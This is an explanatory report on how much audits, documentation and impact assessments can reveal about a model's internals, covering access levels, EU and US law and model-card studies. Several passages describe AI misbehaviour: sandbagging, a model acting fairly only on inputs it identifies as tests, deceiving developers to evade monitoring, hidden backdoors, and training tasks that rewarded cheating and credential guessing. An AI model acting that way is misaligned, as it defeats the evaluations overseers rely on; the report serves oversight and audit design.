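# What AI audits, documentation and impact assessments can detect about model internals

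## Model internals and the levels of access an inspector can have

Laws on artificial intelligence rely mostly on documentation, impact assessments and audits to find out whether a system is fit for use. These tools are easy to apply to written records and to a system's visible behaviour. But a model stores what it has learned in a very large collection of numbers, and how much an inspector can find out about those numbers depends on the access the developer gives.

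Documentation is the description of a model that its developer writes, usually before release, and revises when the model changes. The developer draws on its design records, its knowledge of the training data and the results of its own tests.

An impact assessment is a written analysis of whom a system may affect and how. The organisation that plans to use the system often writes it before use begins. The assessment is based on the system's intended purpose, the people and setting concerned, and whatever the developer has disclosed.

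An audit is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria. The developer's own staff or an outside party can carry it out before or after release. Depending on their access, auditors work from the system's outputs, company records, interviews with staff and, less often, the numbers inside the model.

### What a trained model consists of

An ordinary program does what somebody wrote it to do. In April 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gave the example of a food-delivery app that accepts tips because a programmer added that function. He wrote that systems such as language models are "grown more than they are built". Programmers write the code that defines the model's structure and training procedure, and training then sets the values of the model's parameters.

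The smallest unit, a neuron, is simple enough to work out by hand. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as turning negative values into zero. With two inputs:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

If the inputs are 2 and 3, the weights 0.5 and 1, and the constant −1, the neuron produces 3. If the second weight is −1 instead, it produces 0. The weights and constants are the model's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. The result, a, is an activation, which the model recomputes for every input. "Model internals" means both the parameters and the activations.

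Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its activations to the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes how an image model's early layers may detect edges while deeper ones combine these into faces. These roles emerge during training without anyone assigning them, as an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

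Language models do the same with text, which they process in tokens of about four characters in English. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 has 80 layers and represents each token as 8,192 numbers. One token therefore produces 655,360 activations, and a job application of 4,000 characters produces more than 600 million, not counting the intermediate values within each layer. Newer models are much larger. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) released V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them to process each token. Anyone can download all the parameters, but none is labelled with its function.

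Source code is a poor guide to what a model has learned, because two models can share every line of code and still behave quite differently if their parameters differ. Older statistical systems are easier to inspect. A credit-scoring formula with twenty inputs may have about twenty parameters, each attached to a named input, so an inspector who can read the formula can see which inputs raise the score.

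### A screening model with a favourite employer

Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications. For each one, the model outputs yes or no to an interview. The company trained it on past hiring decisions, and many of the managers who made them had once worked at the same firm, Calder. The model has learned to favour applicants who mention Calder, whatever they did there. The code contains no rule about Calder, nobody at the company knows of the preference, and the model's explanations of its decisions refer to skills and experience.

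The example is invented, but researchers have found similar cases. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that, in simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted if the screening model had written their résumé summary than if a person had. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added a single line naming a college alumni network to anonymised résumés. The models could infer race from the college and become biased, but the reasons they wrote for their decisions sounded neutral.

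### What each level of access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gave an early description of the levels of access, using terms borrowed from software testing. Black-box access lets an inspector send inputs and read outputs, white-box access lets them examine everything inside the model, and grey-box access lets them examine only part of it. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built and deployed the system.

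*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current taxonomy. It puts information about the model on a separate scale, adds another for the time an evaluator gets, and combines the scales into three access levels, from AL1 (outputs and minimal information) to AL3 (full internals and comprehensive information). The paper is about tests for dangerous capabilities, but its distinctions also apply to a hiring tool.

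| What the inspector gets | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Black-box | Black-box |
| Word probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| A limited view of activations | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| All activations and gradients | White-box | White-box |
| Fine-tuning on the inspector's own data | White-box | Grey-box |
| Training data, documents, deployment details | Outside-the-box | Separate scale |
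| Time | Not on the ladder | Separate scale |

The term "grey-box" is ambiguous. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for a company that runs somebody else's model and holds the logs, prompts and records of tool use, but can't see the internals. An audit report that mentions only "grey-box access" could mean this or partial access to the internals, so it is better to name what the inspector could read.

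An inspector who sees only outputs can take real applications, insert or remove a line about Calder, and compare the answers. This would reveal the preference within an afternoon, provided the inspector thinks to test for Calder. An inspector who varies only names and pronouns, because of discrimination law, will miss it. Casper and colleagues argue that there are too many possible inputs to test them all, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter. Charnock and colleagues include some useful additions at this level of access: earlier versions of the model from during training, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the model's raw written reasoning, and the ability to turn the filters around it on or off.

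Word probabilities make small preferences visible. A language model computes a score z for every token it could produce next and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Software then picks a token. Say the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.64 with the Calder line and 0.60 without it. If the software always picks the more likely answer, both applicants get a yes and the outputs don't show the difference. If it draws at random, each estimate from 100 draws per version has an error of about five percentage points, so the four-point gap can't be distinguished from chance. An inspector who can read the probabilities sees the gap after two queries, at least where the model answers without reasoning in writing first. This access carries some risk for the developer, since Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can use the probabilities to work out details of the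 architecture.

Activations show which distinctions the model makes while producing an answer, including those that don't appear in the answer. The inspector can collect activations from applications with and without the Calder line and train a probe, a small classifier, to tell the two sets apart. A successful probe proves little by itself, because a model has to register the names in any text it processes. To test whether the distinction affects the decision, the inspector alters the activations, for instance by removing the component that tracks Calder, and runs the model on the same application again.

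Even a well-chosen internal measure can mislead. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) describes a hiring task in which models judged 111 résumés for an IT job, and each candidate was scored along a direction in the activations that stood for expertise. Accepted candidates scored higher on average than rejected ones in Google's Gemma models, but rejected candidates often scored higher in Llama-3-8B.

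A gradient measures how much a chosen output would change if some number in the calculation changed very slightly. An inspector can use gradients of the "yes" score to rank the words of an application by their influence, which might identify Calder as influential even if nobody had suspected it. Gradients also help the inspector search for inputs that make a model fail, though this works less smoothly for text than for images because a word can't change by a tiny amount.

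Permission to fine-tune lets an inspector train the model further on examples of their choosing. This is mainly useful for bringing out abilities that the developer's safety training suppressed but did not remove. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid such training. Fine-tuning is less useful for investigating the Calder preference, because it changes the parameters and the inspector ends up studying a slightly different model from the one that screens applicants.

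Fine-tuning also shows that the levels of access are not strictly ordered. Developers have offered fine-tuning through an online interface without revealing any parameters, and an interface could in principle offer every other technique in the same way. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, in which the inspector can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy it.

Information around the model tells the inspector where to look. Charnock and colleagues sort it into training data, deployment settings, the developer's own evaluations and its safety measures. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose regular outside audits of the leading developers and would add governance records, the allocation of computing power and interviews with staff. In the screening case, the past hiring decisions would show a surprising number of successful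 applicants from Calder, and logs would show how the model has treated real applicants from there. The training data alone cannot show what the model learned, since two models trained on the same decisions may pick up different patterns. Charnock and colleagues also do not treat one kind of access as a replacement for another. They judge that a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, stays very hard to find through queries even for an evaluator who has the full dataset.

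Few inspectors get full access to a model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports that developers' own teams typically have full access, trusted outside auditors have partial access, regulators have partial or full access, and independent researchers and users see only outputs. Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model.

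### Four kinds of claim

How much access an inspector needs depends on the claim. One claim might be that applicants who mention Calder get interviews more often than equally qualified applicants who do not. This is about a rate in the outputs, so an inspector can settle it with enough paired applications. But the result applies only to the kind of application and the instructions the inspector used. Karvonen and Marks, for example, tested models that showed minimal racial or gender bias in a simple set-up, and found differences in interview rates of up to 12% once the prompt included realistic details such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%.

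People may also disagree about which rate to judge a model by. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in how often the tool wrongly predicted that a defendant would reoffend. The developer answered that its scores were equally well calibrated across groups, meaning that a given score indicated the same risk in every group. More access to the model would not have resolved the dispute, because the two sides used different definitions of fairness.

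A capability is something the model can do under some conditions. For example, the screening model might be able to recognise former Calder staff from project names and office locations, even with the firm's name deleted. Reliable success on a fair test proves that it can. Failure is much weaker evidence that it cannot. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) points out that a different prompt might have drawn the ability out, and that a strong model might conceal it.

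A model's tendency to behave in a certain way is easy to confuse with how often it does so in tests. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour, such as biases or an appetite for risk, and criticises the usual measures for merely averaging behaviour over a set of tests. In the Calder model, the preference may decide many cases in a batch of middling applications. If every applicant in a batch is excellent, they all get interviews and the measured gap is zero, though the model has not changed. A claim about a tendency covers untested inputs, so it needs some explanation of what causes the behaviour.

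The hardest claim to establish is that a model lacks a hidden property, such as being swayed by an employer's name or anything else irrelevant. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee this without further assumptions. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a related limit for abilities, describing the examiner and the model by the inputs each can tell apart. A model that draws finer distinctions than its examiner can always answer as though it drew coarser ones, but it cannot fake a distinction it is unable to draw. A passed test therefore shows the minimum a model can distinguish, never the maximum, and more persistent prompting does not change this. A screening model that acted on the Calder line only in applications it classified as real would look even-handed in every test it identified as a test.

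Access to a model's internals can give an inspector stronger evidence that a property is absent, but not proof. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If no classifier could determine from the model's internal representations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than many harmless transcripts. But a classifier can also fail because it isn't sensitive enough. Mahran shows that a probe that gives the same reading for two different internal states cannot prove that the model fails to distinguish them. An inspector who reports that a property is absent therefore has to say which instrument they used and how small a difference it could have detected.

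## What current laws require to be known about a model

How far an inspector can look inside a model depends partly on what the law entitles them to see. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It sets separate duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A high-risk system either serves a purpose on the Act's list, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing, or forms part of a regulated product such as a medical device. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks. Under the Act, whoever develops a system or model is its provider, and whoever uses a system is its deployer. The company with the Calder preference trained its own screening model and uses it, so it is both.

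The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the screening company puts its model into service before the deadline and does not significantly change the design, the high-risk rules may never apply to it. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act.

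### High-risk systems

| Provision | What someone has to show | Who has to show it | Outside access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11, Annex IV | How the system works and how the provider built and tested it | Provider, in a technical file for the authorities | None |
| Article 13 | How to interpret and use the output | Provider, in instructions for deployers | None |
| Article 14 | That a person can oversee the system | Provider, through the system's design | None |
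| Article 43, Annex VI | That the system meets the Act's requirements | Provider, checking its own work | None |
| Article 43, Annex VII | The same | Provider, to an outside assessor | Parameters, as a last resort |
| Article 86 | What part the system played in a decision | Deployer, to the person affected | None |

Annex IV comes closest to requiring an account of what a model has learned. The provider must describe the system's general logic, its main design choices, what it is designed to optimise for and "the relevance of the different parameters". A provider can explain each parameter in a credit-scoring formula that has twenty. It can describe a language model's architecture and training objective, but not what each of its billions of parameters contributes. The screening company could truthfully write that its model is optimised to reproduce past hiring decisions, and Calder would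 not appear in the file. Annex IV also requires test reports covering potentially discriminatory impacts, but a former employer is not a characteristic that discrimination law protects, so the company would have little reason to test for it. Under the Omnibus, small and medium-sized companies may supply all this on a simplified form.

Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and Article 14 requires that the person overseeing it can "correctly interpret" that output. Neither sets a standard for how accurate an interpretation must be. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that seem to have influenced the output most, would satisfy a permissive reading of Article 14. Such a map would not prove that the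 overseer has understood the model correctly.

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, worked out how an assessor might check each duty. Their scheme has no legal force, but it gives an idea of what compliance would involve. They divided the checks into controls, which examine procedures and safeguards, and tests, which measure how the system performs. They also recorded whether each check targeted the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the finished product. All seven checks for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over from the system, and none targets the model. Only one of the seven checks for robustness targets the model, and an assessor can do it from outputs by comparing the model's confidence scores with its actual performance.

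For most of the listed purposes, including hiring, the provider assesses itself. Under Annex VI, it checks its own quality management system, examines its technical file and confirms that the development process matches the file. The procedure does not require anyone to look at activations. The alternative is assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for the task. According to the European Parliament and Council, biometric systems are currently the only listed systems to which notified bodies are relevant, and even their providers can assess themselves if they have applied the official technical standards. Regulated products follow the procedure in their own sector's law, which for many medical devices involves a notified body.

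A notified body begins with the technical file. It can get access to the training and test data where relevant, ask the provider for more evidence and run tests itself. Under point 4.5 of Annex VII, it can also examine the trained model and "its relevant parameters", but only if this is necessary, all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient, and it makes a reasoned request. The Omnibus text also applies point 4.5 to regulated products.

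This order protects trade secrets and keeps most assessments cheap. But it is poorly suited to finding hidden defects, because the notified body has no grounds for its request if a defect leaves no trace in the documents or test results. National market surveillance authorities, which police systems already on sale, must meet a similar condition under Article 74 before they can demand source code, which would not help in the Calder case.

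Article 86 gives people affected by a system a right to an explanation. A rejected applicant could ask the company for a clear and meaningful account of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The company can only pass on what it knows, so it would probably mention skills and experience. The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk but not Article 86 itself, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on the right before December 2027. Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out an impact assessment, but it does not give them access to the model's internals either.

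### General-purpose models

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. Articles 53 and 55 set out duties for providers, and neither mentions activations. Article 53 requires providers to document how they trained and tested the model and to give the documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, on request. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, try to make them fail, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

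The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, whose safety and security chapter is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Signing is voluntary. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but following it is not conclusive evidence that a developer has met its obligations under the Act. The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

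Appendix 1.3.2 of the Code lists ten tendencies, or "propensities", that could make a model dangerous:

- misalignment with human intent
- misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights
- using its capabilities harmfully, for instance to manipulate or deceive
- "hallucinating", producing misinformation or obscuring sources
- discriminatory bias
- unreliable performance
- lawlessness, meaning conduct without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person would have
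- pursuing goals, harmfully resisting changes to them, or seeking power
- colluding with other AI systems
- failing to coordinate with other AI systems, or coming into conflict with them

A hidden objective could fall under several of these headings. The list is meant to help developers identify risks, so they must consider its items and, where relevant, evaluate the model for them, but they do not have to prove that any tendency is absent. Tendencies also carry less weight than capabilities when a developer decides whether a model is safe enough to release. For the four risks that every signatory must analyse, including loss of human control, the Code requires thresholds based on the model's capabilities, and thresholds based on its tendencies are optional.

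Appendix 3.2 requires developers to use techniques that minimise the risk of deception during evaluations, including sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability on a test. It mentions adjusting the computing time, usage limits, tools and supporting software available to the model, improving the prompts and fine-tuning the model. These techniques all aim to draw out better performance, and none involves reading activations. They are only examples, however, and the Code requires techniques that are at least state of the art. If reading activations became the best way to catch sandbagging, developers would arguably have to do it.

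Appendix 3.4 explicitly mentions model internals. Everyone who evaluates a model under the Code, inside or outside the company, must have adequate access to it, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" (logits are the raw scores behind the word probabilities). The appendix also mentions the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures. Evaluators should also have enough time, in most cases at least 20 business days.

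The developer makes the first judgement about what access is "appropriate" and may take into account the security risk of giving outsiders deeper access. But the Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a developer could not easily refuse access to activations if an evaluation depended on it. Developers must also tell the AI Office what access they gave. For the evaluations themselves, the AI Office receives mostly results and descriptions of method, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and it can ask for more samples.

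Appendix 3.5 requires that independent external evaluators also test the model, with the same standard of access. One of two exemptions applies if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, but failed to appoint any. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The other exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which must either have been through the full process or have been on the market before the Code came out. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on simple benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless gains. It also must not raise a materially different risk scenario or have any known differences that would materially increase the risk. This is a sensible way to compare capabilities but much weaker for hidden tendencies,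 because two models with the same scores could differ in ways nobody has looked for.

External researchers who study a model after release get less access. Measure 3.5 gives them the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning and a version with fewer safety measures, but it does not mention activations.

Measure 9.2 requires the developer to carry out a root-cause analysis after a serious incident. The analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any failed safeguards. An internal cause could count as one of these factors, but the developer isn't obliged to look for one. For example, an assistant might leak customer data after receiving a cleverly worded message. A report that identifies the message, the leaked data and the filter that missed the attack would seem to meet the requirement, even if nobody had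 investigated why the model complied.

Article 92 also allows the Commission to examine a general-purpose model itself, either to check compliance when the provider has supplied insufficient information or to investigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the access the Commission can demand, which may include the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that runs it, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while interacting with it. This seems to cover reading and altering activations, although the regulation does not use that word. The Commission may ask for everything the provider's own employees can see, and more. It can make the provider switch off any logging that would track the inspectors, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the examination.

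These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have announced any Article 92 evaluation as of early December 2026, so nobody outside it knows how much of this access it will demand.

### The United States

American law has no equivalent of Article 92. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, though the act does not require them to hire any.

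SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. This requirement is the closest the law comes to regulating hidden objectives, and it applies only after someone has noticed the deception.

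New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Later amendments brought it close to California's law, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither law expressly entitles the state or an outside evaluator to examine a model's parameters or activations. Both laws would also exclude a small hiring tool like the Calder screener. New York City's bias-audit law covers some hiring tools, but it requires audits of their outcomes.

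Bills in Congress would go further, but none is law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three newer proposals that would set up evaluations under a regulator in the Commerce Department: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

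### The audit gap

In May 2026 Seth and Sankarapu, of the company Lexsi Labs, argued that governments have started to require assurances that nobody can check. For each of 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, they compared the level of access that its accepted evidence presumes with the level that independent verifiers can routinely get. If verifiers get less than the evidence presumes, they call the difference the "audit gap". They rated an instrument green if verifiers have enough access, amber if a controlled-access arrangement could close the gap, and red if closing it would take access that verifiers do not have at any scale.

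Sixteen of the 21 were rated amber and three red. The red ones were the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, SB 53, and SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, was the only one rated partly green, because it mostly tests for specific things such as robustness to given inputs. A United Nations resolution received no rating.

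The ratings rest on the argument that a model that hides a property during testing produces the same results as a model without it. Seth and Sankarapu therefore accept output tests as sufficient for assessing bias, robustness and the presence of a capability, but not for establishing the absence of deception or hidden objectives. That limit is hard to dispute, but accepting output tests for the other properties is a little generous, given how much the bias that Karvonen and Marks measured depended on the test conditions.

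The ratings are less solid, and they depend heavily on Seth and Sankarapu's judgement. They rate SB 53 red and Article 55 of the AI Act amber, although both have the same access entry, outputs plus documentation. They explain the red rating by attributing to SB 53 a claim that models have no hidden objectives. SB 53 contains no such claim, and requires developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish what they did. Seth and Sankarapu concede that many instruments deliberately require a documented process instead of a verified result, so part of the gap is by design. They also say SB 53 has no civil penalties, but California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

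The paper checked only four of the 21 entries against the legal texts, and the Code of Practice was not one of them. It recorded the Code as presuming access to outputs alone, which is hard to reconcile with Appendix 3.4. Correcting the entry would make the gap larger by the paper's own measure, because the Code would then presume more access than evaluators usually get. But the correction would also weaken the claim that regulators have settled for evidence from outputs. The Commission's July 2026 regulation, which came out after the paper, weakens that claim too.

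EU law now allows more access to the largest general-purpose models than evaluators are known to have used. Seth and Sankarapu's case is stronger for high-risk systems, where most providers will assess themselves and a notified body can reach the parameters only after other ways of checking the system have failed. Their case is also stronger in the United States, where a developer can comply with SB 53 without letting anyone outside the company look inside the model. They propose a voluntary pilot in which verifiers would reproduce measurements of a model's internals.

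## What model documentation records and leaves out

Most of what outsiders know about a model comes from documents its developer wrote. They range from a few lines posted with a downloadable model to reports of more than 200 pages. Some are public, and others go only to regulators or customers.

### From datasheets to system cards

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like those electronics manufacturers supply with components. Its creators would record why they collected the data, where it came from, who gathered it and which uses it does not suit. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document covering a model's purpose, training data, test results and known limits. They wanted developers to report results separately for groups such as men and women, because an average can hide poor performance for one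 group.

Both formats record how somebody built and tested something. Neither has a section for what the model learned.

The EU's *Model Documentation Form* records similar information in a fixed layout. The European Commission publishes it with the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice, and developers of general-purpose models can use it to meet their duty to document their models. The recommended lengths are about 20 words on the model's architecture, 100 on its main design features, 400 on the training process and 200 on the reasons for the main training choices. Developers also record the number of parameters, the origin and size of the training data, the steps they took against bias in the data, and the computing power and energy they used.

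The form's field on training repeats a phrase from the AI Act about "the relevance of different parameters". Its sample answer shows that developers can meet this requirement by describing how the parameters got their values, without explaining what any of them does. In the sample, the developer began with random weights, adjusted them with a standard algorithm to predict the next word, and then trained the model further on human preferences. The form has no field for evaluation results or for studies of the model's internals, although developers of models with systemic risk report their evaluations to the AI Office separately.

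Few people will read a completed form. Companies that build products on the model receive their part without asking, but it omits the description of the training process. The AI Office has to request the information, stating a legal basis and asking only for what it strictly needs. National authorities request it through the AI Office. The public gets a separate summary of the training content, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* says helps copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights.

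The leading developers also publish system cards, which are much longer and consist mostly of test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is a typical example. The two products have identical parameters. Fable has more safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is available directly only to vetted users. The card runs to more than 200 pages and covers dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, responses to harmful requests, the model's safety when it acts as an agent, alignment, model welfare and general ability.

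Anthropic's account of how it trained the model is less than a page long. It describes the data as "a proprietary mix of publicly available information from the internet", other datasets, and text generated by other models. It doesn't give the amount of data or list the sources. Anthropic released version 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences in the training summary in that version's card.

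In a risk report, by contrast, the developer argues that the danger from its models is acceptable and gives evidence for each step. Anthropic published one in August 2026, and the September card updates that argument for the new model, so readers need both documents to follow the reasoning. In the card, for example, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", and refers to the risk report's discussion of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

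### Which entries an outsider can check

A reader's ability to check a document depends mainly on whether the developer has released the model's parameters.

| Entry | Parameters public | Parameters private |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes, by loading the model | No |
| Training data | Only if the developer also releases the data | Only if the developer also releases the data |
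| Training method | Only by repeating the training, with the developer's code and data | No |
| Results of capability tests | Yes, with the same prompts and code | Partly, through the online service |
| Results of safety tests | Yes, with the same prompts, code and safeguards | Partly, if the tested version is on sale |
| Findings about activations | Yes, with the same method and inputs | No |

Even public parameters reveal little about a model's training data or training method. Someone who downloads a model can count its parameters in minutes, but can't tell from them which documents the developer used. If a developer claims to have removed personal data before training, an outsider can try to make the model produce some. Any personal data it produced would cast doubt on the claim, but a failed attempt would not confirm that the data had been removed.

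### How complete the documents are

The largest early study, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), examined 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as of October 2022. Only 32,111, about 43%, had a model card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. An automated keyword search found a section on training in 74.3% of cards, on limitations in 17.4% and on evaluation in 15.4%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 47% covered evaluation and 39% covered limitations.

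A section can have a heading and still contain little information. Of the training sections, 32.7% described the data and 39.5% gave technical settings such as the number of passes through the data. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections contained results. These were usually averages over a whole test set, which Mitchell and colleagues had wanted developers to break down.

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, and downloads rose moderately afterwards. The employee could write respectable cards for models that other people had trained, which suggests that a card can look complete without containing much that only the developer knows.

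Cards have since become more common but not much fuller. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on the same site, found cards for 67% of them, with a median length of about 238 words. In July 2026, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) scored 97,940 automatically generated inventories of models' components and origins. The average inventory scored 54 out of 100, but the part covering model-card documentation averaged only 19.5% complete.

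Information about internals is especially scarce. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) graded 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90% covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but more than 80% contained nothing on interpretability, the study of how a model produces its outputs. The evaluation figure is far higher than the 2022 figure, but the samples and criteria differ too much to show a trend.

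The best evidence on large commercial developers comes from an annual index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's main model as of May 2025. Seven companies supplied their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two people independently scored every item and agreed on 89.4%. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

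| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Other models that its model derives from | 7 |
| Detailed architecture | 5 |
| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| How well its safety measures work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
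| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

The last row affects how useful the first is. If a model saw the test questions during training, it may have scored well by remembering the answers, and no company disclosed enough for a reader to rule this out.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall is partly due to changes in the index. Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators, tightened several others and left only nine unchanged. Fewer companies also took part than in 2024, when 14 submitted reports. But some of the decline is real, because several companies stopped disclosing information they had published earlier.

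Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency is largely a choice, since IBM met all 34 indicators on data, computing and other resources while Midjourney and Mistral met none. This is only partly persuasive, because a company with a far more expensive model than IBM's has more to lose by disclosing information that helps its competitors. IBM estimated the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite model at $10 million.

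The index measures whether a company disclosed information, not whether that information was correct, and none of its 100 indicators covers what a model has learned. A company could therefore get a full score without knowing whether its model had a preference like the screening model's preference for Calder.

### Three ways a document fails

Documentation sometimes omits a relevant fact because the developer does not know it. Anthropic trained its recent models partly on simulated computer tasks, where a program checks the result and rewards success. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September card, Anthropic noticed suspicious behaviour, audited every task of this type, and found that around half either rewarded cheating or left an opening for it. Some rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and the guessing spread beyond those tasks.

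Anthropic had checked the tasks before, but with older models that were not capable enough to find the loopholes, and it had not repeated the check with newer ones. Anyone who documented the training honestly before the audit would have had no reason to mention a problem. The company with the Calder model is in the same position because nobody there knows about the preference.

Developers can also leave out facts they know. *Behold Mythos!*, an article about the June 2026 release of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists the number of parameters, the architecture, the training data and the training methods as undisclosed. Anthropic must know how many parameters its model has. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but Wan and colleagues found that it did not publish these figures for its 2025 model.

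Companies may leave information out for reasons other than hiding a defect. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits, which discourage companies from describing their data, and to competition over computing power. A regulator may also be able to obtain information that the public can't. A developer that completes the EU form must record the parameter count to two significant figures, and the AI Office can ask for it. But a customer or independent researcher who reads only the public documents can't tell whether the developer withheld a fact or never looked for it.

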